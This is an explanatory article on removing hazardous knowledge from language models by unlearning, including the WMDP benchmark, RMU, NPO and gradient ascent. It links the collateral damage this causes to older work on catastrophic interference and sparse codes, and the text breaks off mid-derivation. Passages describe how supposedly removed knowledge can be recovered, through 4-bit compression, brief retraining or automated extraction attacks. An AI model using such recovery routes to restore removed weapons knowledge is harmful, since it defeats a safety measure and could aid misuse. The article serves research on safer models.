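# Predicting collateral damage when hazardous knowledge is removed from language models

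## What is removed when hazardous knowledge is unlearned, and what counts as collateral damage?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, from which it also learns dangerous material, such as how to engineer pathogens or carry out cyberattacks. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model by changing the model itself, without retraining it from scratch. It rarely removes only the targeted knowledge. For example, a model that can no longer answer questions about engineered viruses often does worse on ordinary virology too. Collateral damage is this loss of knowledge that the developer meant to keep.

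Collateral damage from unlearning resembles a much older problem in neural networks called catastrophic interference, in which a network that trains on something new can abruptly lose what it learned before. Unlearning is itself further training, so research on catastrophic interference might explain the damage, and might even let a developer predict it before removing the knowledge. Whether it does depends a good deal on what counts as damage.

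A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular input, and their pattern is the model's representation of that input. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient measures, for each weight, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly adjusting the weights in small steps against the gradient. Most of the difficulty with unlearning arises because each weight helps process many different inputs.

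### The forget set and the retain set

Unlearning uses two collections of text. The forget set contains the texts or facts whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set contains other texts, which the developer uses during unlearning to preserve the model's remaining abilities. In the standard version of the problem, as *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it, all the training data is split into these two sets, and the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

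A developer who worries about bioweapons wants to remove an ability rather than particular documents, and the forget set is only a sample of texts related to that ability. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, separate two goals that are both called "unlearning": removing the effect of particular training data, and suppressing a kind of content in the output. A developer can delete a paper on virus design from the data and retrain the model, but the model learns the general idea of how to synthesise a toxic molecule from many documents, so there is no single file to delete. The retain set is also a sample. Most of what a model knows is in neither set, including most of the knowledge that collateral damage affects, which is close to the forget set in topic or wording.

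Protection built into a model's weights remains when someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere, whereas a filter placed in front of the model is lost. This matters because nobody can close an open-weight model again after release, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Even so, unlearning remains mostly a research technique. Most leading developers filter their training data instead, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), as OpenAI did with biosecurity material for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Developers who keep their weights private can also use classifiers to block dangerous requests. The nearest documented case of removal in a commercial model is Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities during training,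 but did not describe the method, and also added blocking safeguards.

### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers usually test the removal of hazardous knowledge on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built it for more than $200,000 and described it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The model's answer is the option letter it gives the highest probability.

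WMDP measures hazardous knowledge by proxy. A public exam on how to build weapons would help people who want to build them, so the WMDP questions cover precursors, components and closely related topics instead. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The harmless level is general science, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell, and the most dangerous level includes things like a recipe for smallpox. WMDP tests the expert knowledge in between, such as reverse genetics (methods for reconstructing viruses) or the reverse engineering of software. The plan is to remove this middle level so that the most dangerous level goes with it, while keeping as much of the harmless level as possible.

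A good part of the knowledge targeted for removal is useful to somebody. WMDP includes questions on viral vectors, which are engineered viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues say this research has significant benefits for gene therapy, but they judged that wide public access to the knowledge offers little value and could do harm. A gene therapist who uses the model as a research assistant would probably call the loss damage, though it counts as success on the benchmark.

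The scores are also limited evidence of whether a model could be misused. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. The argument about low scores assumes that wrong answers reflect missing knowledge, but a model can answer wrongly despite having the knowledge. The team measured chemistry knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

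### Three ways to write down "forget this"

An unlearning method is mostly an objective that further training minimises. Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $D_f$ the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model assigns to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$.

**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards. Training lowers the prediction loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

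$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The objective is to make the forget texts as improbable as possible, in the hope that this approximately undoes the training on those texts and nothing else.

Used alone, gradient ascent tends to wreck the model. Its objective has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Its steps also do not shrink, as Zhang and colleagues show for a small classifier that multiplies an input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights and turns the results into probabilities. The gradient for the weights of the correct label is $(1-p)\,x$, where $p$ is the probability of that label. In ordinary training the gradient fades as $p$ climbs towards 1, so the weights settle, but in gradient ascent it approaches $x$ as $p$ falls towards 0. The updates therefore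 stay large even after the model has forgotten the example, and they keep changing weights that the rest of the model also uses.

Zhang and colleagues observed this on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, where the task is to forget some of the authors and keep the others. The model's general usefulness dropped quickly to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse too, because it was measured by closeness to a model never trained on the authors to be forgotten, and such a model still writes coherent sentences.

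**Negative preference optimization**, or NPO, is their repair. It borrows from preference training, which tunes a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO keeps only the worse answers, and the forget set supplies them. With $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before unlearning, the objective is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

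NPO makes each forget text less probable than it was at the start, and its updates weaken as that probability falls. The added 1 inside the logarithm keeps the objective from falling below zero. If $r$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, each example's gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r$ is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With $\beta = 1$, once a text has become a hundred times less probable, the factor is about 0.02 and the example has almost no effect on the update. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

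The change in the formula is small, but Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Combined with a term for ordinary training on the retain set, NPO forgot half of the TOFU data with reasonable results, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning**, or RMU, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the activations. Li and colleagues introduced it alongside WMDP. They pick one layer of the network and a random direction $u$, a vector of length 1 that stays the same throughout. Let $M_\theta(t)$ be the activations at that layer for a token $t$ in the model under change, and $M_0(t)$ the activations in a frozen copy of the original. The objective has two parts:

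$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \in D_f}\left\| M_\theta(t) - c\,u \right\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in D_r}\left\| M_\theta(t) - M_0(t) \right\|^2 .$$

(The averages run over the tokens of each text and then over the texts.) The forget part pushes the activations for hazardous text towards one meaningless vector, $c\,u$, whose size is set by the constant $c$. Unlike the gradient ascent objective, it has a minimum, which it reaches when those activations equal $c\,u$. The retain part keeps the activations for harmless text near their original values, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing large activations from an early layer, so the model can't process hazardous input coherently. They update only the chosen layer and the two before it.

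None of the three forget terms refers to neighbouring knowledge, so only a retain term can protect it, and that term covers only the texts in the retain set. For RMU, the forget set in biology was a collection of papers from PubMed, the database of biomedical research, and in cybersecurity a filtered crawl of the code-hosting site GitHub. Li and colleagues also assembled harmless texts from the same two fields as retain sets, but did not use them because a retain set similar to the forget set led the model to relearn what it had just lost. RMU worked better with a quite different retain set, and they settled on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They acknowledge that RMU then cannot precisely separate the biology to remove from the biology to keep, and their unlearned models lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

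### Damage compared with what?

Showing that a model has lost something requires comparison with a model, or at least a standard, that still has it. Researchers use the original model before unlearning or a retrained reference, which is trained from scratch without the forget set. Both comparisons rest on a judgment about what the developer wants the model to know.

These can give different results for a single harmless fact. Introductory virology courses teach that influenza A carries its genome in eight separate pieces. Suppose the forget set is a large collection of influenza research papers, and that the original model gets this fact right in 90 of 100 phrasings of the question, while the unlearned model gets it right in 55 (these numbers are invented). A model trained from scratch without the papers gets 60, because many of the texts that mention the eight pieces were among them. The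 unlearned model is therefore 35 points below the original but only 5 below the retrained model. The other 30 points would be lost even by retraining without the papers. A developer building a tutor for nursing students wants the full 90, so the whole 35-point drop counts as damage, even though retraining would have caused most of it too. A developer who wants to remove all molecular detail about influenza sees no damage here, and may think 55 is too high.

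The two comparisons can even lead to opposite conclusions. If the unlearned model had scored 75, it would be 15 points below the original, which counts as damage, but 15 points above the retrained reference, which counts as incomplete forgetting.

The original model is the easiest reference to use, since the developer already has it. Li and colleagues use it when they compare scores before and after RMU on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. But this comparison counts every change as damage, including changes that follow from the removal request itself. For this reason, Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, use a retrained model as the reference. They count a loss as collateral forgetting only if retraining would have avoided it. They compare the unlearned and retrained models example by example, because an average over all the kept examples can hide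 a sharp loss on a few of them.

Using a retrained model as the reference raises two problems specific to hazardous knowledge. First, retraining a large model just for comparison costs far too much. Dolgova and Stich can retrain because they work with small image classifiers, and TOFU adds the facts to forget in a short final round of training that takes little compute to repeat. Research on data filtering comes closest to providing this reference for large language models. *DETER* (2026) compares models trained on filtered data with models treated by RMU, at several sizes, though it mainly tests how well each resists attempts to restore the knowledge. Second, leaving documents out does not guarantee that a model cannot work out the hazardous knowledge from the rest, which is why Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard", the usual name for retraining, in quotation marks. A retrained model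 might piece together a dangerous procedure from harmless chemistry. Matching the reference would then be the wrong goal, because a developer would want the unlearned model to know less than the retrained one.

The third reference is the developer's intention, which defines what counts as damage. Nobody can compute it, so someone has to specify it as a set of questions the model must still answer, and damage outside those questions goes undetected. The other two references are proxies for this intention, useful as long as one remembers what each leaves out.

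### Dependence, overwriting and suppression

An unlearned model may get a neighbouring fact wrong even when everyone agrees that the fact should have survived. This can happen in three different ways, and the wrong answer looks the same in each case.

A lost fact may have depended on the removed content. A model can't explain why laboratories have special safety rules for reverse genetics unless it knows what reverse genetics is. Li and colleagues rely on such dependence in WMDP, where they expect that unlearning research on enhanced pathogens will also remove much of what a person would need to develop new viruses. Harmless knowledge can depend on the removed content in the same way. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, observe that the knowledge to be removed is rarely isolated, and that forgetting one of TOFU's invented authors means forgetting the author's birthplace, parents and books too.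 A model retrained without the removed content would also lose these facts, so keeping them requires a narrower target rather than a better unlearning method.

A fact can also be lost when it doesn't depend on the removed knowledge, because the update overwrites weights that the two share. A model retrained without the target would still have the fact, so a better method could in principle have preserved it. Dolgova and Stich made a network that recognises handwritten digits forget the digit 9. Accuracy on the remaining digits fell relative to retraining, and it fell more for digits whose representations were closer to those of the 9. They also prove a version of this for gradient ascent in linear regression, where the extra error on a kept example grows with the square of its overlap with the deleted one. These results cover only image classifiers and linear models, so separate evidence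 is needed to show that language models behave the same way.

The last possibility is that the fact is still in the weights and the model has merely stopped producing it. Li and colleagues raise this possibility about their own method, RMU, which "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. They also report some evidence against it. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the activations, did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated attack that had extracted the answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps produced only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps. But the attack used only one question from each of the two fields, and a linear probe detects only what is easy to read from the activations, which RMU deliberately distorts.

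Later work suggests that unlearning often suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under 4-bit compression, a routine way to reduce the memory a model needs by storing each weight less precisely. Compression cannot teach a model virology, so if the answers return afterward, the model still had the knowledge after unlearning.

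Harmless knowledge related to the hazardous topic can also be suppressed, and RMU seems prone to causing this. RMU leaves the weights in the layers after the chosen one unchanged. If a harmless question about viruses produces early activations much like those of a dangerous question, RMU will scramble them too, and the later layers will be unable to use them, even though any virology knowledge stored in those layers remains intact.

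A retrained reference model, where one exists, identifies dependence, because it fails on the same questions. Telling overwriting from suppression requires trying to recover the fact, for example by compressing the model or briefly training it on unrelated text. Recovering the fact without teaching it again shows that it was suppressed, but failing to recover it is much weaker evidence of overwriting, because a different method might have worked.

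Applying research on catastrophic interference to unlearning requires this distinction, because a theory of how new learning overwrites old learning makes no prediction about facts that depended on the target. If a benchmark score combines all three losses, such a theory can seem less accurate than it is, or seem to explain damage that it doesn't.

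## Why do neural networks lose old knowledge when trained on something new, and when do sparse codes prevent it?

In the 1980s psychologists began to model human memory with small neural networks, and by the end of the decade they had found that the networks forget very differently from people. Someone who memorises a second list of words loses the first one gradually. A network can lose the first list almost completely after a few rounds of training on the second. Robert French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reviews a decade of attempts to explain this and to cure it. ("Connectionist" is an older word for neural-network models of the mind.)

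Most of these networks had an input layer for the question, a hidden layer, and an output layer for the answer. Activations usually lay between 0 and 1, and the hidden layer's representations are the ones that matter here. Researchers trained the networks with backpropagation, which computes the gradient for every weight by working backwards from the error in the output. Developers still train language models this way, so the results may apply to them too, though language models are enormously larger.

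### Addition facts and word lists

The best-known demonstration of this forgetting is a 1989 experiment by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who taught single-digit addition to a network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. They trained it on 17 "ones" problems (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, and then trained it only on the 17 "twos" problems. According to French's review, its score on the ones fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent within the first five passes through the twos. After five more passes it was 1 per cent, and by 15 passes the network got none of them right.

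Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, reproduced the effect by rebuilding the network with the same settings and running it five times on sets of 16 problems. The average number of correct answers fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five passes.

The network's digit encoding made this a hard case. Three neighbouring input units represented each digit, so 1 and 2 shared two of their three units. The problems 1+3 and 2+3 therefore shared five of their six digit units but needed different answers. French identifies very similar inputs with quite different outputs as the combination most likely to cause catastrophic forgetting.

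McCloskey and Cohen's other experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory. People in that study learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal" (the A–B list), and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives (the A–C list). They forgot the first list slowly. The network had an extra input that marked which list a question came from, so the two sets of answers did not contradict each other. Even so, it recalled almost none of the A–B pairs after an amount of A–C training that left people recalling about half. When asked for an old adjective, it tended to produce something like the new one. The network could learn both lists when they were mixed together in training, so it had enough capacity for both.

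Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that had to recognise items they had studied earlier. He also found that as the networks learned more, their ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or went up and down, whereas in people it normally improves.

### A wrong answer does not prove that the knowledge is gone

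These experiments counted a fact as forgotten when the network gave the wrong answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that a wrong answer was enough to show forgetting, so they used a test from nineteenth-century memory research called savings. If some of the old learning survives, relearning the fact should take less time than learning it took originally.

They trained the network on the ones, then on the twos, and then on the ones again together with the threes, which were new to it. The ones recovered from 12.5 per cent correct to 86.3 per cent in three passes. This recovery alone doesn't show that the knowledge had survived, because retraining also teaches, and over the first five passes the network did about as well on the threes. The better evidence is that over 25 passes it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, while a fresh network learned the two sets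 equally well. So some trace of the ones had survived, although a good part of the quick recovery probably came from general practice at addition.

The same mistake is possible in unlearning. If a developer fine-tunes an unlearned model on virology and its scores recover, that alone doesn't show that the knowledge survived. The developer also needs to know how fast the model learns equally difficult material it never knew. French adds that later studies also found cases where relearning was slow, so at least some catastrophic forgetting is more than superficial.

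Hetherington and Seidenberg also give, in effect, an early example of damage to neighbouring knowledge. They took a model that had learned to read 2,897 one-syllable words aloud and trained it 20 times on "pint". Its error on "tint", which has nearly the same spelling but a different vowel sound, rose steadily. Two training trials on "tint" then brought the error below where it had started.

### Overlap in the hidden layer

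Why should learning one thing damage another? French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, proposed that the damage follows directly from the overlap of representations, and that less overlap would mean less forgetting. He measured overlap by taking, for each hidden unit, the smaller of its two activations, and averaging over all $n$ units:

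$$\text{overlap}(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(a_i, b_i).$$

Suppose one input produces the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2). The smaller values for each unit are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overlap is 1.2/4 = 0.3. Most of it comes from the third unit, which is highly active for both inputs. The patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have an overlap of zero.

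Overlap matters because backpropagation barely changes the weights of a nearly inactive unit. Training on a new item therefore mostly changes the weights attached to the units that the item activates strongly, so it mainly degrades the network's memory of old items that rely on those same units.

A lookup table is the limiting case. Each entry is stored separately, so adding one never disturbs another, but the table can't generalise to inputs it doesn't contain. An ordinary network generalises because similar inputs share units, and this sharing also causes it to forget. French concluded that "you can't have it both ways" and looked for intermediate representations, which he called semi-distributed.

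He found some support in ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories. Each of its hidden units responds only to inputs close to a particular point, and the model doesn't forget catastrophically. Widening the region each unit responds to makes the representations overlap more and increases interference.

Forgetting depends on error as well as overlap, as French noted in a short workshop summary, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (1993). It is worst when high overlap coincides with a large error, meaning a large gap between the network's output and the target output. If the network already gets the new item right, training barely changes the weights, so the item's overlap with others hardly matters.

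### Activation sharpening

French's remedy pushes the network towards representations with a few very active units and many quiet ones. He called it activation sharpening. For each training item the procedure is:

1. Run the item through the network and record the hidden activations.
2. Choose the $k$ most active hidden units and raise each activation from $A$ to $A + \alpha(1 - A)$. Lower each of the others from $A$ to $A - \alpha A$.
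3. Treat the difference between the old and the sharpened activations as an error, and backpropagate it to the weights between the input and the hidden layer. The item will then produce a slightly sharper pattern next time.
4. Run the item through again and train the whole network on the output error as usual.

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $k = 1$, hidden activations of (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5) become (0.68, 0.40, 0.32, 0.40). A single step changes the activations only a little, but after many repetitions one unit dominates.

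French tested this on a network with eight units in each layer. It learned eleven associations and then a new one, after which he counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. The averages over twenty runs were:

| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary backpropagation) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

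The measured overlap broadly followed the same curve. The best $k$ also fits French's tentative rule of sharpening the fewest units that still give every item its own pattern. One active unit out of eight allows only 8 patterns, too few for eleven associations, while two allow 28.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The network was tiny, and French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the averages for the slower conditions may be too low. Sharpening also changes more than overlap, because it keeps altering the weights after the network has learned an item. The experiment therefore shows that overlap and forgetting changed together under one treatment, but not that overlap caused the forgetting.

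### The arithmetic of sparse codes

A sparse code is a representation in which only a small share of the units is active for any one input. Its advantage is a matter of counting. Suppose each item activates $k$ of $n$ units, chosen at random. Any unit active for the first item has a chance of $k/n$ of being active for the second, and the first item has $k$ such units, so the expected number of shared units is

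$$k \times \frac{k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n}.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ units and half of them active, two unrelated items share 250 active units on average. With only $k = 20$ active, they share 0.4 on average, and about two thirds of all pairs share none. There are more than $10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 units from 1,000, so a network won't run out of sparse codes of this size.

The formula helps explain why larger networks did not solve the problem. McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of hidden units without reducing interference much, Ratcliff found that adding units did not reduce it, and Hetherington and Seidenberg got similar results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units. If half of the units are active regardless of the layer's size, two unrelated items still share half of their active units. Extra units help only if each item still activates a small number of units.

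Overlap still builds up as the memory fills. Suppose the network with $k = 20$ has stored 1,000 unrelated items. A new item will share at least one unit with about a third of them, though usually just one of its 20 units. Each new item does a little damage to many old ones, and eventually the damage adds up.

Sparse Distributed Memory, Pentti Kanerva's 1988 memory model, behaves much like this. It has a million storage locations, and French explains that it writes each item to about 1,000 of them, or 0.1 per cent. By the formula, two unrelated items share about one location. New items do little harm until the memory holds somewhat under 100,000 items, when each location has been written to nearly 100 times. Beyond that, it begins to lose old items and can't store new ones either.

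This assumes that the codes are random. Codes for related items overlap more than random codes would, and they should, because shared units let a network generalize from one virus to another. Two passages about viral replication might share 12 of their 20 active units but share almost none with a passage about medieval trade. A sparse code can therefore protect knowledge of history from an update about viruses, but it protects the rest of virology much less. Most of the damage that concerns developers after unlearning is to related knowledge of this sort.

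### What sparse codes cost, and where they failed

French expected sharpening to make a network generalise less well, because fewer units contribute to each answer. In his 1999 review, he reports that some studies found this, and that the networks also became worse at telling items apart. But Stephan Lewandowsky, whose results appear in the 1993 workshop summary, found that sharpening reduced interference in his simulations without harming generalisation. He found that generalisation did suffer in models that avoid overlap by narrowing the range of inputs to which each hidden unit responds.

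Sharpening had a different weakness in that it failed on large data sets. French attributed this to very localised representations having too few distinct patterns for all the items. That is a real limit with eight hidden units and two active, but the counting above suggests it would matter much less in a layer with thousands of units.

French later found that low overlap in a sparse code does not guarantee protection against forgetting. On one data set, sparse representations hardly overlapped, yet they failed to reduce forgetting and often made it worse. On the same data, he more than halved forgetting with a method that kept representations well separated while spreading each one over many units, so a code can be well separated without being sparse.

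Making the inputs orthogonal, so that they share no component, gave mixed results too. Lewandowsky reported that it significantly reduced interference, while Ratcliff still saw a serious problem. Interference may persist because the hidden layer can map two quite different inputs to similar activations.

All the networks described so far began with random weights, which is unrealistic as a model of a child learning arithmetic. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington (1993) first trained a network on a large random sample of the kind of material it would learn later, and interference almost disappeared. Of the findings discussed here, this one matters most for language models.

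French gives two explanations of this result. In the workshop summary, French attributes it to less overlap, because the pretrained network gave new items more nearly orthogonal representations than an untrained one did. In the 1999 review, French stresses that in a regular domain, such as the spelling and sounds of a language, new items closely resemble what the network already knows and so do not interfere. This second explanation depends mainly on how well new items fit the old rules, since an item that follows them produces little error and so changes the network little. Both explanations may be true, but they have different consequences for unlearning.

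### Sparse updates in language models

Language models don't normally use the kind of sparse codes French had in mind. Each layer of a standard model includes a feed-forward network. All of that network's weights help process every token, so changing any of them can affect any text.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one of these blocks in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a memory layer of a million slots. For each token, the layer runs four parallel lookups, each selecting only 32 slots, and combines the contents of those slots. Different pieces of text can therefore use largely different weights.

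They then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and measured how much its score dropped on Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. The score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and by 71 per cent with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. With sparse memory fine-tuning it fell by only 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

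The memory layer alone did not achieve this. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot that the new fact used, the model still forgot a great deal, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. They therefore updated only the 500 slots most specific to the fact. To find them they used a score from document search, which is high when a slot is busy on the current batch of text and seldom used elsewhere:

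$$s(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{|B_i|+1}.$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the batch uses slot $i$, $B$ is a collection of background batches, and $B_i$ contains the background batches that use slot $i$. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches of ordinary web text. If the new fact uses two slots equally often, but one appears in 999 background batches and the other in 4, the logarithms are about 0.001 and 5.3, so the rarer slot scores roughly 5,300 times higher. When the team ranked slots only by use on the new fact, the model learned about as much but forgot more.

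Part of the gain came from the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW for the other two, because each method did best that way. When all three methods used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less, but its advantage was smaller. AdamW uses momentum, which keeps changing a weight for some time after its gradient has dropped to zero, so a unit's weights can change while it is inactive. Sparse activity therefore protects old knowledge only if the updates are sparse too. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which built Kanerva's ideas into modern networks, named this problem "stale momentum".

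A developer who wants to unlearn something usually has an ordinary model without a memory layer. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, show that a memory layer can be added to an existing model. They replaced three feed-forward blocks in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, and trained the new memory on general conversations to repair the damage from the replacement. The model then learned new facts with less forgetting than under full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning also made it worse at school mathematics. But the replacement discards the original weights of three blocks and whatever knowledge they held, so in unlearning it would cause collateral damage before the removal began.

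Neither team tried to remove anything. If a developer used the same ranking to decide which slots to erase, the choice of background text would be critical. Ordinary web text rarely covers reverse genetics or introductory virology, so slots that serve both would look specific to the hazardous material, and the method would pick them for erasure. Using harmless virology as the background text might prevent this, at least where the two subjects have separate slots.

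A sparse autoencoder provides a sparse code without replacing any part of the model. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Some features correspond to recognisable topics, so a developer could try to unlearn a topic by suppressing its features whenever they become active. This can leave the weights unchanged, which avoids overwriting, but suppressing a feature that is active for both dangerous and harmless virology will still affect both. If the suppression happens outside the weights, anyone who downloads the model can also leave it out.

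Sparse training data does not by itself produce sparse codes. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, trained small networks on artificial data whose underlying features they controlled. When each example contained fewer features, the networks stored features in directions that overlapped more, an arrangement called superposition. Yet more overlap did not always lead to more forgetting. The networks mostly lost features that they represented weakly and that also overlapped heavily with others, while they retained strongly represented features well. The networks were also trained on old examples throughout, which partly protected them from forgetting. If the pattern holds in language models, removing hazardous knowledge is more likely to damage obscure harmless facts near the forget set than well-known ones.

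### What carries over to unlearning

Unlearning requires a model to respond differently to similar inputs, which is what made the addition experiment so destructive. A question about how to enhance a virus is similar to one about how a vaccine works, but the developer wants the model to answer only the second. The overlap account predicts the most damage to harmless material whose representation is closest to that of the forget set, as Dolgova and Stich found in their image classifiers.

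When a network learns the twos, though, its error shrinks as it improves, so the updates fade. Under gradient ascent, unlike under NPO and RMU, the updates stay large, so the same overlap can do far more damage. This may be why gradient ascent wrecked the whole model on TOFU, since updates that never fade would eventually affect almost everything the model knows through even a small overlap. Differences in overlap alone do not easily explain that result.

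Pretraining's effect on forgetting is harder to judge. *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* reports that large pretrained image and language networks forget much less when they learn new tasks than networks trained from scratch, and that this advantage grows with the size of the model and of its pretraining data. This agrees with McRae and Hetherington. But Lin and colleagues' pretrained model still lost most of its score on other questions after ordinary fine-tuning on a stream of single facts, so pretraining may not be enough to keep unlearning from harming a large language model.

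The two explanations of the pretraining result lead to different predictions about unlearning. If pretraining protects a network by keeping representations separate, a large model should also have some protection during unlearning. But most of that protection should disappear if pretraining works because new material fits what the network has already learned, since unlearning trains the model to assign low probability to a sensible virology paper. That paper follows the same rules of English and biology as thousands of harmless ones, so an update that makes it improbable also works against what the model has learned about those rules.

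The order of learning is also different. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned the ones addition facts before it saw any of the twos. A language model learns dangerous and harmless virology from the same mixed text, often the same documents, so its weights are a joint solution to both. The classic experiments tested adding new knowledge to old, so they don't directly measure the effect of removing one part of a joint solution.

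## Why does changing one fact in a network change others?

For a single layer of a network, a few lines of algebra show how removing one fact affects every other fact. The result supports French's idea that removing a fact does more damage to the facts that overlap with it more. But French measured only the overlap between activations, which is half of what determines the damage.

### The update formula

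A linear layer multiplies a vector of incoming activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the output $z = Wa$. Most of a language model's weights are in layers like this. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, which is the direction in which changing $z$ would raise the loss fastest. The gradient with respect to the weights is then, by the chain rule, the matrix $g a^\top$, whose entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is $g_r a_c$.

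To unlearn a fact $f$ by gradient ascent, a developer moves the weights a small step along this gradient. With step size $\eta$, the change is

$$\Delta W = \eta\, g_f a_f^\top.$$

When the model next processes another fact $j$, the layer's output differs by $\Delta W a_j = \eta\, g_f\,(a_f \cdot a_j)$. The dot product of that difference with $g_j$ gives the approximate change in the loss on $j$:

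$$\Delta L_j \approx \eta\,(a_f \cdot a_j)(g_f \cdot g_j).$$

If the vectors for the two facts have equal lengths, the effect on fact $j$ is the intended effect multiplied by two cosines, one between the facts' activations and one between their gradients. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The activation cosine is high when the layer receives similar inputs for both facts. The gradient cosine is high when the same change in the layer's output would worsen both answers.

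Suppose the fact to remove concerns one particular virus. With invented numbers, three kept facts might fare as follows:

| Kept fact | Activation cosine | Gradient cosine | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a related virus enters cells | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72% |
| How bacteria resist antibiotics | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% |
| Which towns joined a medieval trade league | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.5% |

A fact with an activation cosine of 0.9 but a gradient cosine of 0.05 would receive only 4.5 per cent of the change, yet by French's measure it would be at the same risk as the related virus. In a real language model the share can be large. Sondej and Yang (2025) found in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that making a model unlearn the capital of France also made it unlearn the capital of Spain, 84 per cent as strongly.

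The effect on a kept fact also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If the model already gives the correct answer a probability near 1, $g_j$ is short at the output, so the first steps of unlearning should barely affect that fact.

Every token and every layer adds a term of the same kind, and these terms sum to $\eta$ times the dot product of the two facts' gradients over all the weights.

### The part that two facts share

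Why would two facts have similar activations in the first place? Often because both contain something general, such as the subject of virology or the grammar of a question. Let $s$ be a direction that stands for this shared content, and let $u$ and $v$ be directions specific to each fact, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. Take

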